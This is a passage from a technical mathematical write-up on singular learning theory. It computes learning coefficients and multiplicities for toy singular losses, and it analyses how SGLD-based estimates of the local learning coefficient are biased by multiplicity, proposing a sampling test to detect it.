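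½·E[tanh²(x)]·(a·b)² ≤ K ≤ ½·E[x²]·(a·b)².

The bounds hold for any inputs that have a finite mean square and are not always 0. For x = ±√2, the two constants are 0.39 and 1. The comparison rule then gives a learning coefficient of 1/2 at every zero, with multiplicity 2 at a = b = 0 and multiplicity 1 at the other zeros.

Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, offers another route for networks whose output is a polynomial in x with coefficients that depend on the weights. The average squared output then lies between two positive constant multiples of the sum of the squared coefficients. Aoyagi states that the result extends to analytic functions such as tanh. The expansion of a·tanh(b·x) has coefficients a·b, −a·b³/3, 2a·b⁵/15, .... Each is a multiple of a·b, so the sum of their squares is (a·b)² times a factor that is close to 1 when b is small.

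The nonlinearity changes only the constant added to log n in the marginal likelihood Z(n). For x = ±√2 and the box [−1, 1]², Z(n) is √(π/n)·(log n + 2.59), while the exact product has 1.96 in place of 2.59. At n = 10⁶ the two free energies differ by 0.04.

The learning coefficient and multiplicity depend on how the activation function behaves at 0. The table uses x = ±√2 throughout.

| Output of the unit | K near a = b = 0 | Pair at a = b = 0 |
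|---|---|---|
| a·tanh(b·x) | about (a·b)² | (1/2, 2) |
| a·max(0, b·x), the ReLU unit | exactly ½·(a·b)² | (1/2, 2) |
| a·(b·x)² | exactly 2·a²·b⁴ | (1/4, 1) |
| a·σ(b·x), with σ the logistic function | about a²/8 | (1/2, 1) |

The logistic function equals 1/2 at 0, so setting b = 0 does not make the unit's output zero. The loss is zero only on the line a = 0, so its zero set has no crossing. Aoyagi finds a similar agreement between ReLU and linear units in networks with one hidden layer by dividing the input space into regions where the same units are active.

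### A chain of scalar weights

A deeper network without nonlinearities gives higher multiplicities. Let y = w1·w2···wL·x + noise, with L weights in a row and a true slope of 0. With the same inputs as before, K = (w1·w2···wL)². The zeta function over the box where every weight lies between −1 and 1 is a product of L equal factors,

ζ(z) = (2/(2z+1))^L,

so the pair at the origin is (1/2, L). At a point where exactly r of the weights are zero, the other weights only multiply K by a factor that stays away from 0, and the pair is (1/2, r).

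Aoyagi's formula for linear networks of any width and depth gives λ = 1/2 and m = L when every width is 1 and the true slope is 0, which agrees with the result for the product loss. Adding a bias to each layer gives λ = 1 and m = L, because the biases combine into one free constant in the output, which adds 1/2 to λ. Aoyagi notes that λ falls as linear networks get deeper. In a chain of single units without biases, λ stays at 1/2, so depth reduces the complexity term only through m.

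The leading term of the marginal likelihood integral is

Z(n) ≈ √(π/n)·(log n)^(L−1)/(L−1)!.

For long chains this approximation needs an enormous n, and an exact formula for the volume shows why. If a weight is uniform on [−1, 1], minus the logarithm of its size has an exponential distribution with mean 1. K is below ε when the sum of L such variables exceeds ℓ = ½·log(1/ε). The near-best share of the box is therefore

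√ε·(1 + ℓ + ℓ²/2 + ... + ℓ^(L−1)/(L−1)!).

The last term dominates only when ℓ is much larger than L, that is, when ε is far below e^(−2L). This threshold is about 2·10⁻⁹ for L = 10 and about 4·10⁻⁴⁴ for L = 50.

| L | Pair at the origin | Share of the box with K < 10⁻⁶ | Slope of log V against log ε at 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/2, 1) | 0.1% | 0.500 |
| 2 | (1/2, 2) | 0.8% | 0.437 |
| 3 | (1/2, 3) | 3.2% | 0.376 |
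| 5 | (1/2, 5) | 18% | 0.261 |
| 10 | (1/2, 10) | 84% | 0.059 |

With ten weights, 84 per cent of the box has a loss below one millionth, because a product of ten numbers smaller than 1 is usually tiny. Estimating λ from the slope of log volume against log loss at that point would give 0.06 instead of 0.5.

### Lin's coin-toss model

Lin analyses a model in which someone first flips a coloured coin that comes up blue with probability t. After blue, they toss a fair coin, and after red, a coin that lands heads with probability ω. The observer sees only the final heads or tails, and the probability of heads is t/2 + (1−t)·ω. With x = 2ω − 1 and y = 1 − t, this becomes ½·(1 + x·y). If the true probability of heads is 1/2, the loss is

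K = ½·log(1/(1 + x·y)) + ½·log(1/(1 − x·y)) = −½·log(1 − x²y²).

K is at least x²y²/2 everywhere, and at most 0.576·x²y² where |x·y| ≤ 1/2. In the rest of the parameter square K exceeds 0.14, so that region doesn't affect the learning coefficient or multiplicity. By the comparison rule, these are 1/2 and 2 at x = y = 0, where ω = 1/2 and t = 1. Since t cannot exceed 1, this point is on the edge of the square, and the zero set there is shaped like a T rather than a cross. The multiplicity is still 2 because the remaining half of the neighbourhood contains parts of both lines.

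Lin applies three models to 100 tosses with 53 heads. The marginal likelihood is 7.9·10⁻³¹ for a fair coin, 1.2·10⁻³¹ for a single coin of unknown bias with a uniform prior, and about 3.3·10⁻³¹ for the two-coin model with uniform priors on t and ω. The two-coin model can produce the same distributions as the single biased coin, but its marginal likelihood is nearly three times as high because, as in the regression, the prior on the product x·y is concentrated near 0. That value corresponds to a fair coin, and the data are close to what a fair coin would give.

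For data that match a fair coin perfectly, the marginal likelihood divided by that of a fair coin is Z(N), the integral of (1 − x²y²)^(N/2) over the unit square from the last section. The product s = x·y has density log(1/s) there, so substituting u = s² gives

Z(N) = ¼·∫ u^(−1/2)·(1 − u)^(N/2)·log(1/u) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

Without the logarithm, this would be the beta function B(p, q) = ∫ u^(p−1)·(1 − u)^(q−1) du at p = 1/2 and q = N/2 + 1. Differentiating B with respect to p brings down a factor log u and multiplies B by ψ(p) − ψ(p+q), where the digamma function ψ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. So

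Z(N) = ¼·B(½, N/2 + 1)·[ψ(N/2 + 3/2) − ψ(½)].

For large N, this reduces to the last section's approximation, √(π/8)·N^(−1/2)·(log N + γ + log 2).

At N = 100, the exact value is 0.367 and the approximation gives 0.368. The seven-term expansion in Lin's 2011 slides, which contains the wrong constant found in the last section, gives 0.314, about 14 per cent too low. Lin's 2013 slides repeat the same expansion.

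The derivation in Lin's dissertation explains the discrepancy. It contains two slips:

- It differentiates 2^z as 2^z/log 2, where the correct derivative is 2^z·log 2. This produces the wrong constant next to log N.
- It places the poles of the zeta function at (δ+1)/2 for δ = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Integrating (x·y)^(2δ−2z) over the unit square puts them at δ + 1/2. The terms in N^(−1) and N^(−1)·log N come from poles that do not exist.

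Both versions have their first pole at 1/2, so Lin's leading term, learning coefficient and multiplicity are correct. The next correction after the constant is √(π/8)·N^(−3/2)·(1.05 − ¾·log N). With this correction, the expansion is within 0.00001 of the exact value at N = 100.

### Priors and penalties

A fixed prior that is smooth and positive at the origin does not change the learning coefficient or the multiplicity. Aoyagi proves this with the same argument used for the comparison rule.

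A prior proportional to |w1| does change the pair at the origin, to (1/2, 1), by the monomial rule. The pair is also (1/2, 1) at every other point on the w1-axis, but it is (1, 1) at points on the w2-axis away from the origin, where the ratio for w1 is (1+1)/2. For large n the posterior therefore concentrates near the w1-axis. It spreads evenly along that axis because the factor |w1| cancels the density 1/|w1| that a uniform prior would give there.

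A prior whose density diverges at w1 = 0 has the opposite effect. If the density is proportional to 1/√|w1|, the learning coefficient is 1/4 and the multiplicity is 1 on the whole w2-axis, including the origin.

Penalties on the squared weights need more care, because people who train networks add them in two ways. A penalty added once to the total loss over all the data is equivalent to a fixed Gaussian prior. Weight decay, a penalty added to the average loss per example, grows in proportion to n when we sum over the examples. One formula covers both. Let κ be the total penalty coefficient. Integrating first over w1 and then over w2 gives

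∫∫ exp(−n·w1²·w2² − κ·(w1² + w2²)) dw1 dw2 = √(π/n)·e^x·K₀(x), where x = κ²/(2n).

Here the integral is over the whole plane, and K₀ is a modified Bessel function rather than a loss. For small x, e^x·K₀(x) is close to log(2/x) − γ, and for large x it is close to √(π/(2x)).

| Total penalty κ | Integral for large n | Pair with the same growth |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | √(π/n)·log n | (1/2, 2) |
| Proportional to √n | constant·n^(−1/2) | (1/2, 1) |
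| μ·n, with μ fixed | π/(μ·n) | (1, 1) |

The loss per example in the last row is (w1·w2)² + μ·(w1² + w2²). Its only minimum is the origin, where the Hessian is diag(2μ, 2μ), so the model with the penalty is regular there and λ is 1.

When μ is small, the regular behaviour appears only at large n, since x is large only if n is well above 2/μ². For μ = 0.001, the integral falls locally like n^(−0.63) at n = 10³ and like n^(−0.90) at n = 10⁶. Neither λ = 1/2 nor λ = 1 describes the integral well over this whole range.

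### A true slope that is small but not zero

In the regression without a penalty, a nonzero true slope t0 gives the loss (w1·w2 − t0)². The learning coefficient is 1/2 and the multiplicity is 1 at every point of the smooth hyperbola where this loss is zero. Lin's dissertation contains the corresponding result for the coin model. For example, if the true probability of heads is 0.6, the zero set is a smooth curve and the multiplicity is 1.

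The marginal likelihood integral does not register the change immediately. With a uniform density on [−1, 1]², the prior density of the slope turns Z(n) into a one-dimensional integral, and

Z(n) ≈ √(π/n)·(log n + c(t0·√(2n))).

The function c is the same one that described the effect of sampling noise on the origin's free energy, with the true slope replacing the chance correlation. When n·t0² is small, c is close to 1.96 and the bracket grows with log n, as it does when the true slope is 0. When n·t0² is large, the log n growth cancels and the bracket approaches 2·log(1/t0).

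The table uses t0 = 0.01, for which 1/t0² is 10⁴.

| n | n·t0² | Bracket, true slope 0 | Bracket, true slope 0.01 | Difference in free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 0.01 | 6.57 | 6.55 | 0.003 |
| 10³ | 0.1 | 8.87 | 8.68 | 0.02 |
| 10⁴ | 1 | 11.17 | 9.69 | 0.14 |
| 10⁶ | 100 | 15.78 | 9.22 | 0.54 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁴ | 20.38 | 9.21 | 0.79 |

The bracket stops growing at n = 0.85/t0², or about 8,500 here. The loss at the origin is t0², so with n data points the origin's expected log-likelihood is n·t0² below the best value. Until that deficit reaches about 1, the origin is hard to distinguish from a point on the hyperbola using the data. Past that sample size, the −log log n term in the free energy levels off near its value at n = 1/t0², which is −log(2·log(1/t0)).

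The coin model has the same threshold. If the true probability of heads is 0.53, the loss of a fair coin is 0.0018 per toss, so it takes about 550 tosses for the deficit to reach 1.

### Whether exact singularities matter for trained networks

Critics of singular learning theory object that crossings like this one are fragile because they exist only if the true slope is exactly 0. In a network trained on real data, no unit's ideal contribution is likely to be exactly 0, so these critics argue that the pair (1/2, 2) describes a situation that never occurs. Defenders reply that no one can distinguish a slope near 0 from 0 using finite data, so a near-crossing has the same effect as an exact one.

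For this model, the reply is right when n is below about 1/t0², and the objection is right when n is larger. At n = 100 in the table, the formula for the exact crossing is off from the free energy by 0.003, while the large-n formula for the smooth hyperbola is off by 0.34. At n = 10⁶, the smooth formula is nearly exact and the crossing formula is off by 0.54. All these errors are below one unit, so the dispute matters little when a perturbation changes only the multiplicity. It matters more when a small perturbation changes λ, as the penalty with μ = 0.001 does, because an error of 1/2 in λ changes the free energy by about 7 units at n = 10⁶.

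How small t0 must be for the crossing to matter depends on the amount of relevant data. With 10¹² examples that all bear on the slope, t0 must be below about 10⁻⁶, which favours the critics. But many parts of a large network respond only to rare inputs. If x is nonzero in only a fraction f of the examples and has the same mean square as before within them, the loss is multiplied by f, and the threshold rises to n = 1/(f·t0²). For an input that occurs once in a million examples, only about 10⁶ of the 10¹² examples are relevant, and a slope of up to about 10⁻³ is still indistinguishable from 0.

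The defenders' reply doesn't address a problem with the chain of weights. With L = 10, the pair (1/2, 10) is a poor guide until n is well above e^20, about 5·10⁸, even when the true slope is exactly 0. If the true slope is a nonzero t0, the pair also stops being useful at about n = 1/t0². A useful range of n therefore exists only if t0 is below e^(−10), or about 0.00005, and each extra weight lowers this limit by a factor of e. Outside that range, the slope of log V against log ε at ε ≈ 1/n still describes how much of parameter space fits the data. For the ten-weight chain at n = 10⁶, that slope is 0.06.

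## Measuring the difference with a sampler

*Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023), an early version of *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed the usual way to estimate λ by sampling. For (w1·w2)², we can calculate its estimate exactly.

### The estimate and the sampler

Let L be the average loss on the data and w* the point of interest. The sampler draws weights with density proportional to

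exp(−nβ·L(w) − (g/2)·|w − w*|²).

The inverse temperature β flattens the posterior when it is below 1, and the Gaussian term of strength g holds the sampler near w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ·(average sampled loss − loss at w*).

It works because the average loss is minus the derivative of the log of the marginal likelihood with respect to nβ. If Z is proportional to (nβ)^(−λ)·(log nβ)^(m−1), differentiating gives

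λ̂ ≈ λ − (m − 1)/log nβ.

The multiplicity therefore enters the estimate as a bias that shrinks only logarithmically.

The sampler is usually stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at w* and repeats one small move:

Δw = (ε/2)·(−nβ·∇L(w) + g·(w* − w)) + random noise of variance ε.

The gradient comes from a random batch of the data, so each step takes little computation. If the step size ε is small and the chain is long, the visited points roughly follow the density above.

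Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, following Watanabe. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) treats β as a free choice, because SGLD behaves better at other temperatures. Furman and Lau use a convention that omits the factor 1/2 from the Gaussian term. They also print the prefactor of the estimate as 1/β where it should be β. With β = 1/log n, this error makes the estimate too large by a factor of (log n)², about 190 at n = 10⁶.

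### What a perfect sampler returns

Suppose first that the sampler draws perfectly from the box [−1, 1]², with no Gaussian term and no noise in the data. The exact marginal likelihood from the free-energy section, with nβ in place of n, gives at the origin

λ̂ = ½ − 1/(log nβ + 1.9635).

This is 0.387 at nβ = 10³, 0.437 at 10⁶ and 0.456 at 10⁹. It reaches 0.49 only when nβ is about 4·10⁴².

At an axis point, the estimate quickly approaches 1/2 as nβ grows. For the box of half-side 1/2 around (1, 0), it is 0.476 at nβ = 30 and 0.4998 at nβ = 100.

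The two points have the same learning coefficient, so the 0.11 difference between their estimates at nβ = 10³ comes entirely from the multiplicity. Anyone who read the estimates as learning coefficients would wrongly conclude that λ is smaller at the origin, as with the slopes of log V.

The missing amount comes from the strip where |w1| is below about 1/√(nβ). For any fixed nonzero w1, the average of nβ·w1²·w2² over w2 is exactly 1/2 if w2 has a full Gaussian distribution. In the strip, the box cuts the Gaussian off and the average drops towards 0. The strip's share of the posterior shrinks like 1/log(nβ). A small box around a point on the w1-axis away from the origin does not contain the strip.

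With the usual choice β = 1/log n, the estimated learning coefficient at the origin is 0.356 at n = 10³ and 0.424 at n = 10⁶. Watanabe's criterion for approximating the free energy (WBIC) is the average total loss at the same temperature. The multiplicity lowers WBIC by an amount that tends to 1, whereas it lowers the free energy by about log log n. For the box [−1, 1]² at n = 10⁶, WBIC exceeds the free energy by 2.3. This is consistent with Watanabe's theorem, which allows any error of smaller order than log n, but it means that one run at one temperature cannot recover the log log n term.

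### With the Gaussian term

In practice the Gaussian term replaces the box. At the origin, the integral is the one from the earlier discussion of penalties, with κ = g/2:

Z = √(π/nβ)·e^s·K₀(s), where s = g²/(8nβ).

Differentiating it gives

λ̂ = ½ + s − s·K₁(s)/K₀(s),

where K₁ is the next modified Bessel function. When s is small this simplifies to

λ̂ ≈ ½ − 1/(log nβ + 2.195 − 2·log g).

Comparing the Gaussian's formula with the formula for a box shows that the Gaussian acts like a box of half-side 1.06/√g. The table lists the values a perfect sampler would return.

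| nβ | Origin, box [−1, 1]² | Origin, g = 1 | Origin, g = 100 | Point (1, 0), g = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.387 | 0.390 | 0.061 | 0.475 |
| 10⁶ | 0.437 | 0.438 | 0.354 | 0.500 |
| 10⁹ | 0.456 | 0.456 | 0.427 | 0.500 |

The value 0.061 reflects little of the singularity's effect. At g = 100 and nβ = 10³, the Gaussian term confines both weights to magnitudes of about 0.1, where the loss is so small that the data barely affect the samples. The estimate is informative about the singularity only when nβ is well above g²/8.

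Lau and colleagues make the same point about large g with sample paths. At g = 10,000 the Gaussian term dominates the loss, and at g = 0.0001 the chain moves far from w*, possibly into regions with different loss and degeneracy. They recommend values between 1 and 10 when there are problems with the chains, although they used 100 for a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

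### A test for m = 2

Since λ = 1/2 at every point of the cross, the formula for λ̂ at the origin can be turned round:

1/(½ − λ̂) = log nβ + constant.

The right-hand side is a straight line of slope 1 in log nβ, and the constant depends only on the box or on g. This suggests a procedure:

1. Fix the point and the value of g, and choose several values of nβ that are all well above g² and well below n.
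2. Estimate λ̂ at each, with an error bar from independent chains.
3. Plot 1/(½ − λ̂) against log nβ.
4. Look for a slope of 1, which indicates m = 2.

On the box [−1, 1]², the ideal values of 1/(½ − λ̂) are 8.87, 11.17, 13.48 and 15.78 at nβ = 10³, 10⁴, 10⁵ and 10⁶, so they lie on a line of slope 1 against log(nβ). At a well-isolated axis point, ½ − λ̂ is zero to within the error, so its reciprocal is very large or changes sign between runs, and the points do not form a line. For a loss with m = 3, such as the chain of three weights, the slope tends to 1/2 because the bias is twice as large.

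The condition on g matters because, with g = 100, the slope is 0.91 between nβ = 10⁵ and 10⁶ and reaches 0.99 only between 10⁶ and 10⁹.

Noise in the data is the reason for the upper limit on nβ. The formula subtracts the loss at w*, but a slope slightly different from 0 usually fits a real sample better. This lowers λ̂ by about β·ξ²/2, where ξ is the standard normal variable that describes the chance correlation. Keeping β below 0.01 makes the average effect at most 0.005. Lau and colleagues mention a method of Watanabe's that doesn't use the loss at w*. It runs chains at two temperatures and divides the difference in average total loss by the difference in 1/β. This cancels the noise term to leading order but leaves the bias from the multiplicity. With two nearby temperatures, a perfect sampler at the origin would return ½ − 1/B − 1/B², where B = log nβ + 1.9635, which is slightly further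 from ½ than the single-temperature estimate.

The test needs precise estimates because taking a reciprocal magnifies errors by a factor of B². At nβ = 10⁶, nβ·K has a standard deviation of 0.66 under the posterior, so a standard error of 0.003 requires about 48,000 independent draws. If the estimates at nβ = 10³ and 10⁶ both have that standard error, the error in the slope is about 0.11, which is small enough to tell 1 from 1/2. With a standard error of 0.01, the error in the slope is 0.38, which is too large for the test to be of much use.

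The first method also requires the true λ. A second method avoids this by using the variance of nβ·K as well as its mean. The mean minus the variance equals the rate at which λ̂ rises with log nβ, which is 1/B² at the origin and 0 at an axis point. Because 1/B² is only 0.004 at nβ = 10⁶, the second method requires far more draws than the first.

### How the test fails

**The step size is too large.** At distance w1 along an axis, the loss is a parabola in w2 with curvature 2·w1². For a parabola we can solve the SGLD recursion exactly, and it makes the average of nβ·K equal to

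½/(1 − ε·nβ·w1²/2)

instead of 1/2. At w1 = 1 the estimate is 2 per cent too high when ε = 0.04/nβ, and the chain diverges once ε exceeds 2/nβ. Keeping ε fixed while raising nβ therefore pushes λ̂ upwards along the plot and can carry it past 1/2, where the reciprocal changes sign.

Lau and colleagues call the step size the most important setting. To check it, they compute how often an accept-or-reject test would have accepted the sampler's moves, and they aim for 90 to 95 per cent. Their advice for rates outside that range has the directions swapped, because the step should be made smaller when the acceptance rate is too low.

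**The chain does not travel along the axes.** A chain that starts at the origin must reach the ends of all four arms to sample the posterior properly, but the valley narrows as the chain moves outwards, so random motion tends to bring it back. Away from the centre, and ignoring the Gaussian term, a chain on an arm has a one in five chance of doubling its distance from the origin before halving it.

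Small steps make this worse. Moving a distance of 1 by random steps of variance ε takes about 1/ε steps. With ε = 0.04/nβ, this is 25,000 steps at nβ = 10³ and 25 million at nβ = 10⁶. If the chain runs for 100,000 steps at every temperature, it spreads over a distance of only about 0.06 at nβ = 10⁶. The formula for a smaller box then gives roughly 5 for 1/(½ − λ̂) instead of 15.8. This is below the value at nβ = 10³, so the line slopes down.

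The usual advice is to lengthen the chain until the loss stops rising, and Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward drift can mean λ̂ seriously underestimates λ. At the origin of this loss, a short chain and a larger multiplicity both lower λ̂, and the two effects can be told apart only by how λ̂ depends on nβ.

Gibbs sampling, which draws each weight in turn from its exact conditional distribution, works much better for this loss. Given w1, the weight w2 has a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ·w1² + g), and the same holds with the weights exchanged. Where the Gaussian term is negligible, each round multiplies |w1| by the ratio of the sizes of two independent standard normal variables. The typical step size is therefore constant on a logarithmic scale, and the chain crosses the range from 1/√(nβ) to 1 in a few dozen rounds, even at nβ = 10⁶. This makes Gibbs sampling the practical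 way to see the slope of 1.

**The axis point is too close to the origin.** Even if the neighbourhood is small enough to exclude the origin, the estimate can be wrong when nβ is too low, because every point of the neighbourhood then looks near-best. For the box of half-side a/2 around (a, 0), the estimate comes within 0.003 of 1/2 once nβ reaches 64/a⁴, in line with the tolerance limit a⁴/16 found earlier. This threshold is 64 for a = 1 and 640,000 for a = 0.1. At a = 0.1 and nβ = 10³, even a perfect sampler would return 0.009.

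If the neighbourhood is too large, the sampler measures the origin. With g = 1, the Gaussian around (1, 0) has a standard deviation of 1 and easily covers the crossing. The ideal estimate is then

½ − 1/(log nβ + 3.39),

which is 0.403 at nβ = 10³ and 0.442 at 10⁶. The plot has a slope of exactly 1, and the test reports m = 2 for a point whose multiplicity is 1. Raising nβ does not help, because g decides which points count as local. A value of g around 25/a² puts the origin five standard deviations away.

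Sampler settings used in practice do not always confine the chain to one neighbourhood in this way. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) estimates λ for small transformers with nβ = 30, g = 0.01 and ε = 0.00005, using 8 chains of 4,000 steps and discarding the first 2,500. On the loss (w1·w2)², the Gaussian with this g would allow distances of about 10, but 4,000 steps of this size cover only about 0.45. The chain length, rather than g, would set the size of the neighbourhood, so a perfect sampler's value would poorly predict the result.

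### Published tests on this loss

Lau and colleagues ran two samplers on this polynomial and others. Their model is a regression with slope w1^k1·w2^k2, a standard Gaussian input and noise of variance 1/4, so k1 = k2 = 1 gives the loss 2·(w1·w2)². They drew 1,000 data points with the true weights at the origin, put a uniform prior on [−5, 5]² and set β = 1/log n. The samplers were NUTS, an accurate method that adjusts its path lengths automatically, and SGLD with all the data in each batch, g = 1 and 10,000 steps. They repeated each run ten times with new data.

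The table gives their mean estimates, with standard deviations in brackets. The column for an ideal sampler is calculated from the formulas above, with g = 1 and averaging over the noise in the data.

| Slope in the model | True λ | Ideal sampler | NUTS | SGLD, ε = 0.0001 | SGLD, ε = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w2 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.41 (0.12) | 0.42 (0.13) | 0.45 (0.11) |
| w1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.43 (0.12) | 0.45 (0.14) | 0.47 (0.13) |
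| w1·w2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.33 (0.15) | 0.29 (0.18) | 0.32 (0.14) |

The slopes w1 and w2 produce a single line of zeros, the same geometry as at a point on an axis. The noise term β·ξ²/2 averages 0.07 here, which lowers their ideal estimate from 0.50 to 0.43. The larger step size should add about 0.04, and the last column is indeed a little higher than the one before it.

For the product, the multiplicity lowers the ideal estimate by a further 0.11, to 0.32, and the estimates from all three samplers were within 0.03 of that. (If NUTS explored the whole square without the Gaussian term, its ideal value is about 0.37.) Correct sampling should therefore give low estimates at the origin, and the samplers are probably not at fault. With ten runs, the standard error of each mean is about 0.05, so each sampler's estimates for the product and the single weights differ by roughly two standard errors.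 The paper treats the results as estimates of λ alone and concludes that they correlate well with the true values.

One other case in the same experiment has multiplicity m = 2. Its prior is proportional to |w1·w2|, which makes the learning coefficient at the origin 1. NUTS returned 0.80, and SGLD returned 0.75 and 0.92 at the two step sizes. For g = 1, a perfect sampler would return about 0.85, without allowing for noise.

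But a low estimate alone does not indicate a higher multiplicity. For the slope w1·w2², which has learning coefficient 1/4 and multiplicity 1, the estimates were 0.19, 0.10 and 0.14. Even without noise, the estimate would be 0.22 at these settings, because the leading power of nβ does not yet dominate the next one. This bias shrinks as a power of nβ, while the bias when m = 2 shrinks as 1/log nβ, so estimates at a single temperature are not enough to distinguish them.

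### Tests on larger models, and what they leave out

Furman and Lau noted that the early tests had recovered the true coefficient only for such two-parameter models, and they tested larger ones. In a small ReLU network, with between 100 and 100,000 data points, SGLD agreed with a full-gradient sampler that includes an accept-or-reject step. Because this only compared two samplers, they also tested deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, where Aoyagi's formula gives the true λ, and found close agreement.

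*From Global to Local* (2025) uses deep linear networks to benchmark samplers. The networks have up to about 100 million weights for specially constructed parameters, but only about 10,000 for generic ones, because finding the exact local coefficient there requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, which adapt the step size to each weight, estimated λ best. This fits the difficulty described above, where a single step size has to work in both the wide centre and the narrow arms, although the benchmark does not include (w1·w2)².

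Tests at this scale could hardly detect the multiplicity even if designed to. Lau and colleagues estimate λ at about 1,000 for their MNIST network of 1.9 million weights. Raising m from 1 to 2 lowers an estimate by roughly 0.1, or 0.01 per cent of that value. The effect is visible only when λ is small.

The papers on estimation all define m but do not estimate it. Furman and Lau give the volume law with its logarithmic factor, but take m = 1 to explain what λ means. In the later version of their paper, Lau and colleagues plot the exact multiplicities of randomly drawn deep linear networks next to the exact λ, but their sampling experiments compare only λ. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) defines both numbers through the zeta function, but the two consistent estimators it introduces are both for λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* includes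 m in the volume law but then absorbs it into a remainder of order log log n.

No published experiment appears to estimate m from samples, on this loss or any other. The program by Kosta and Windisch computes m exactly for products of linear functions, so sampling is needed only for losses whose m cannot be computed algebraically. A natural first trial of the slope test would use Gibbs sampling on (w1·w2)² at nβ from 10³ to 10⁶, then SGLD on the same loss to see how much of the slope it reproduces.
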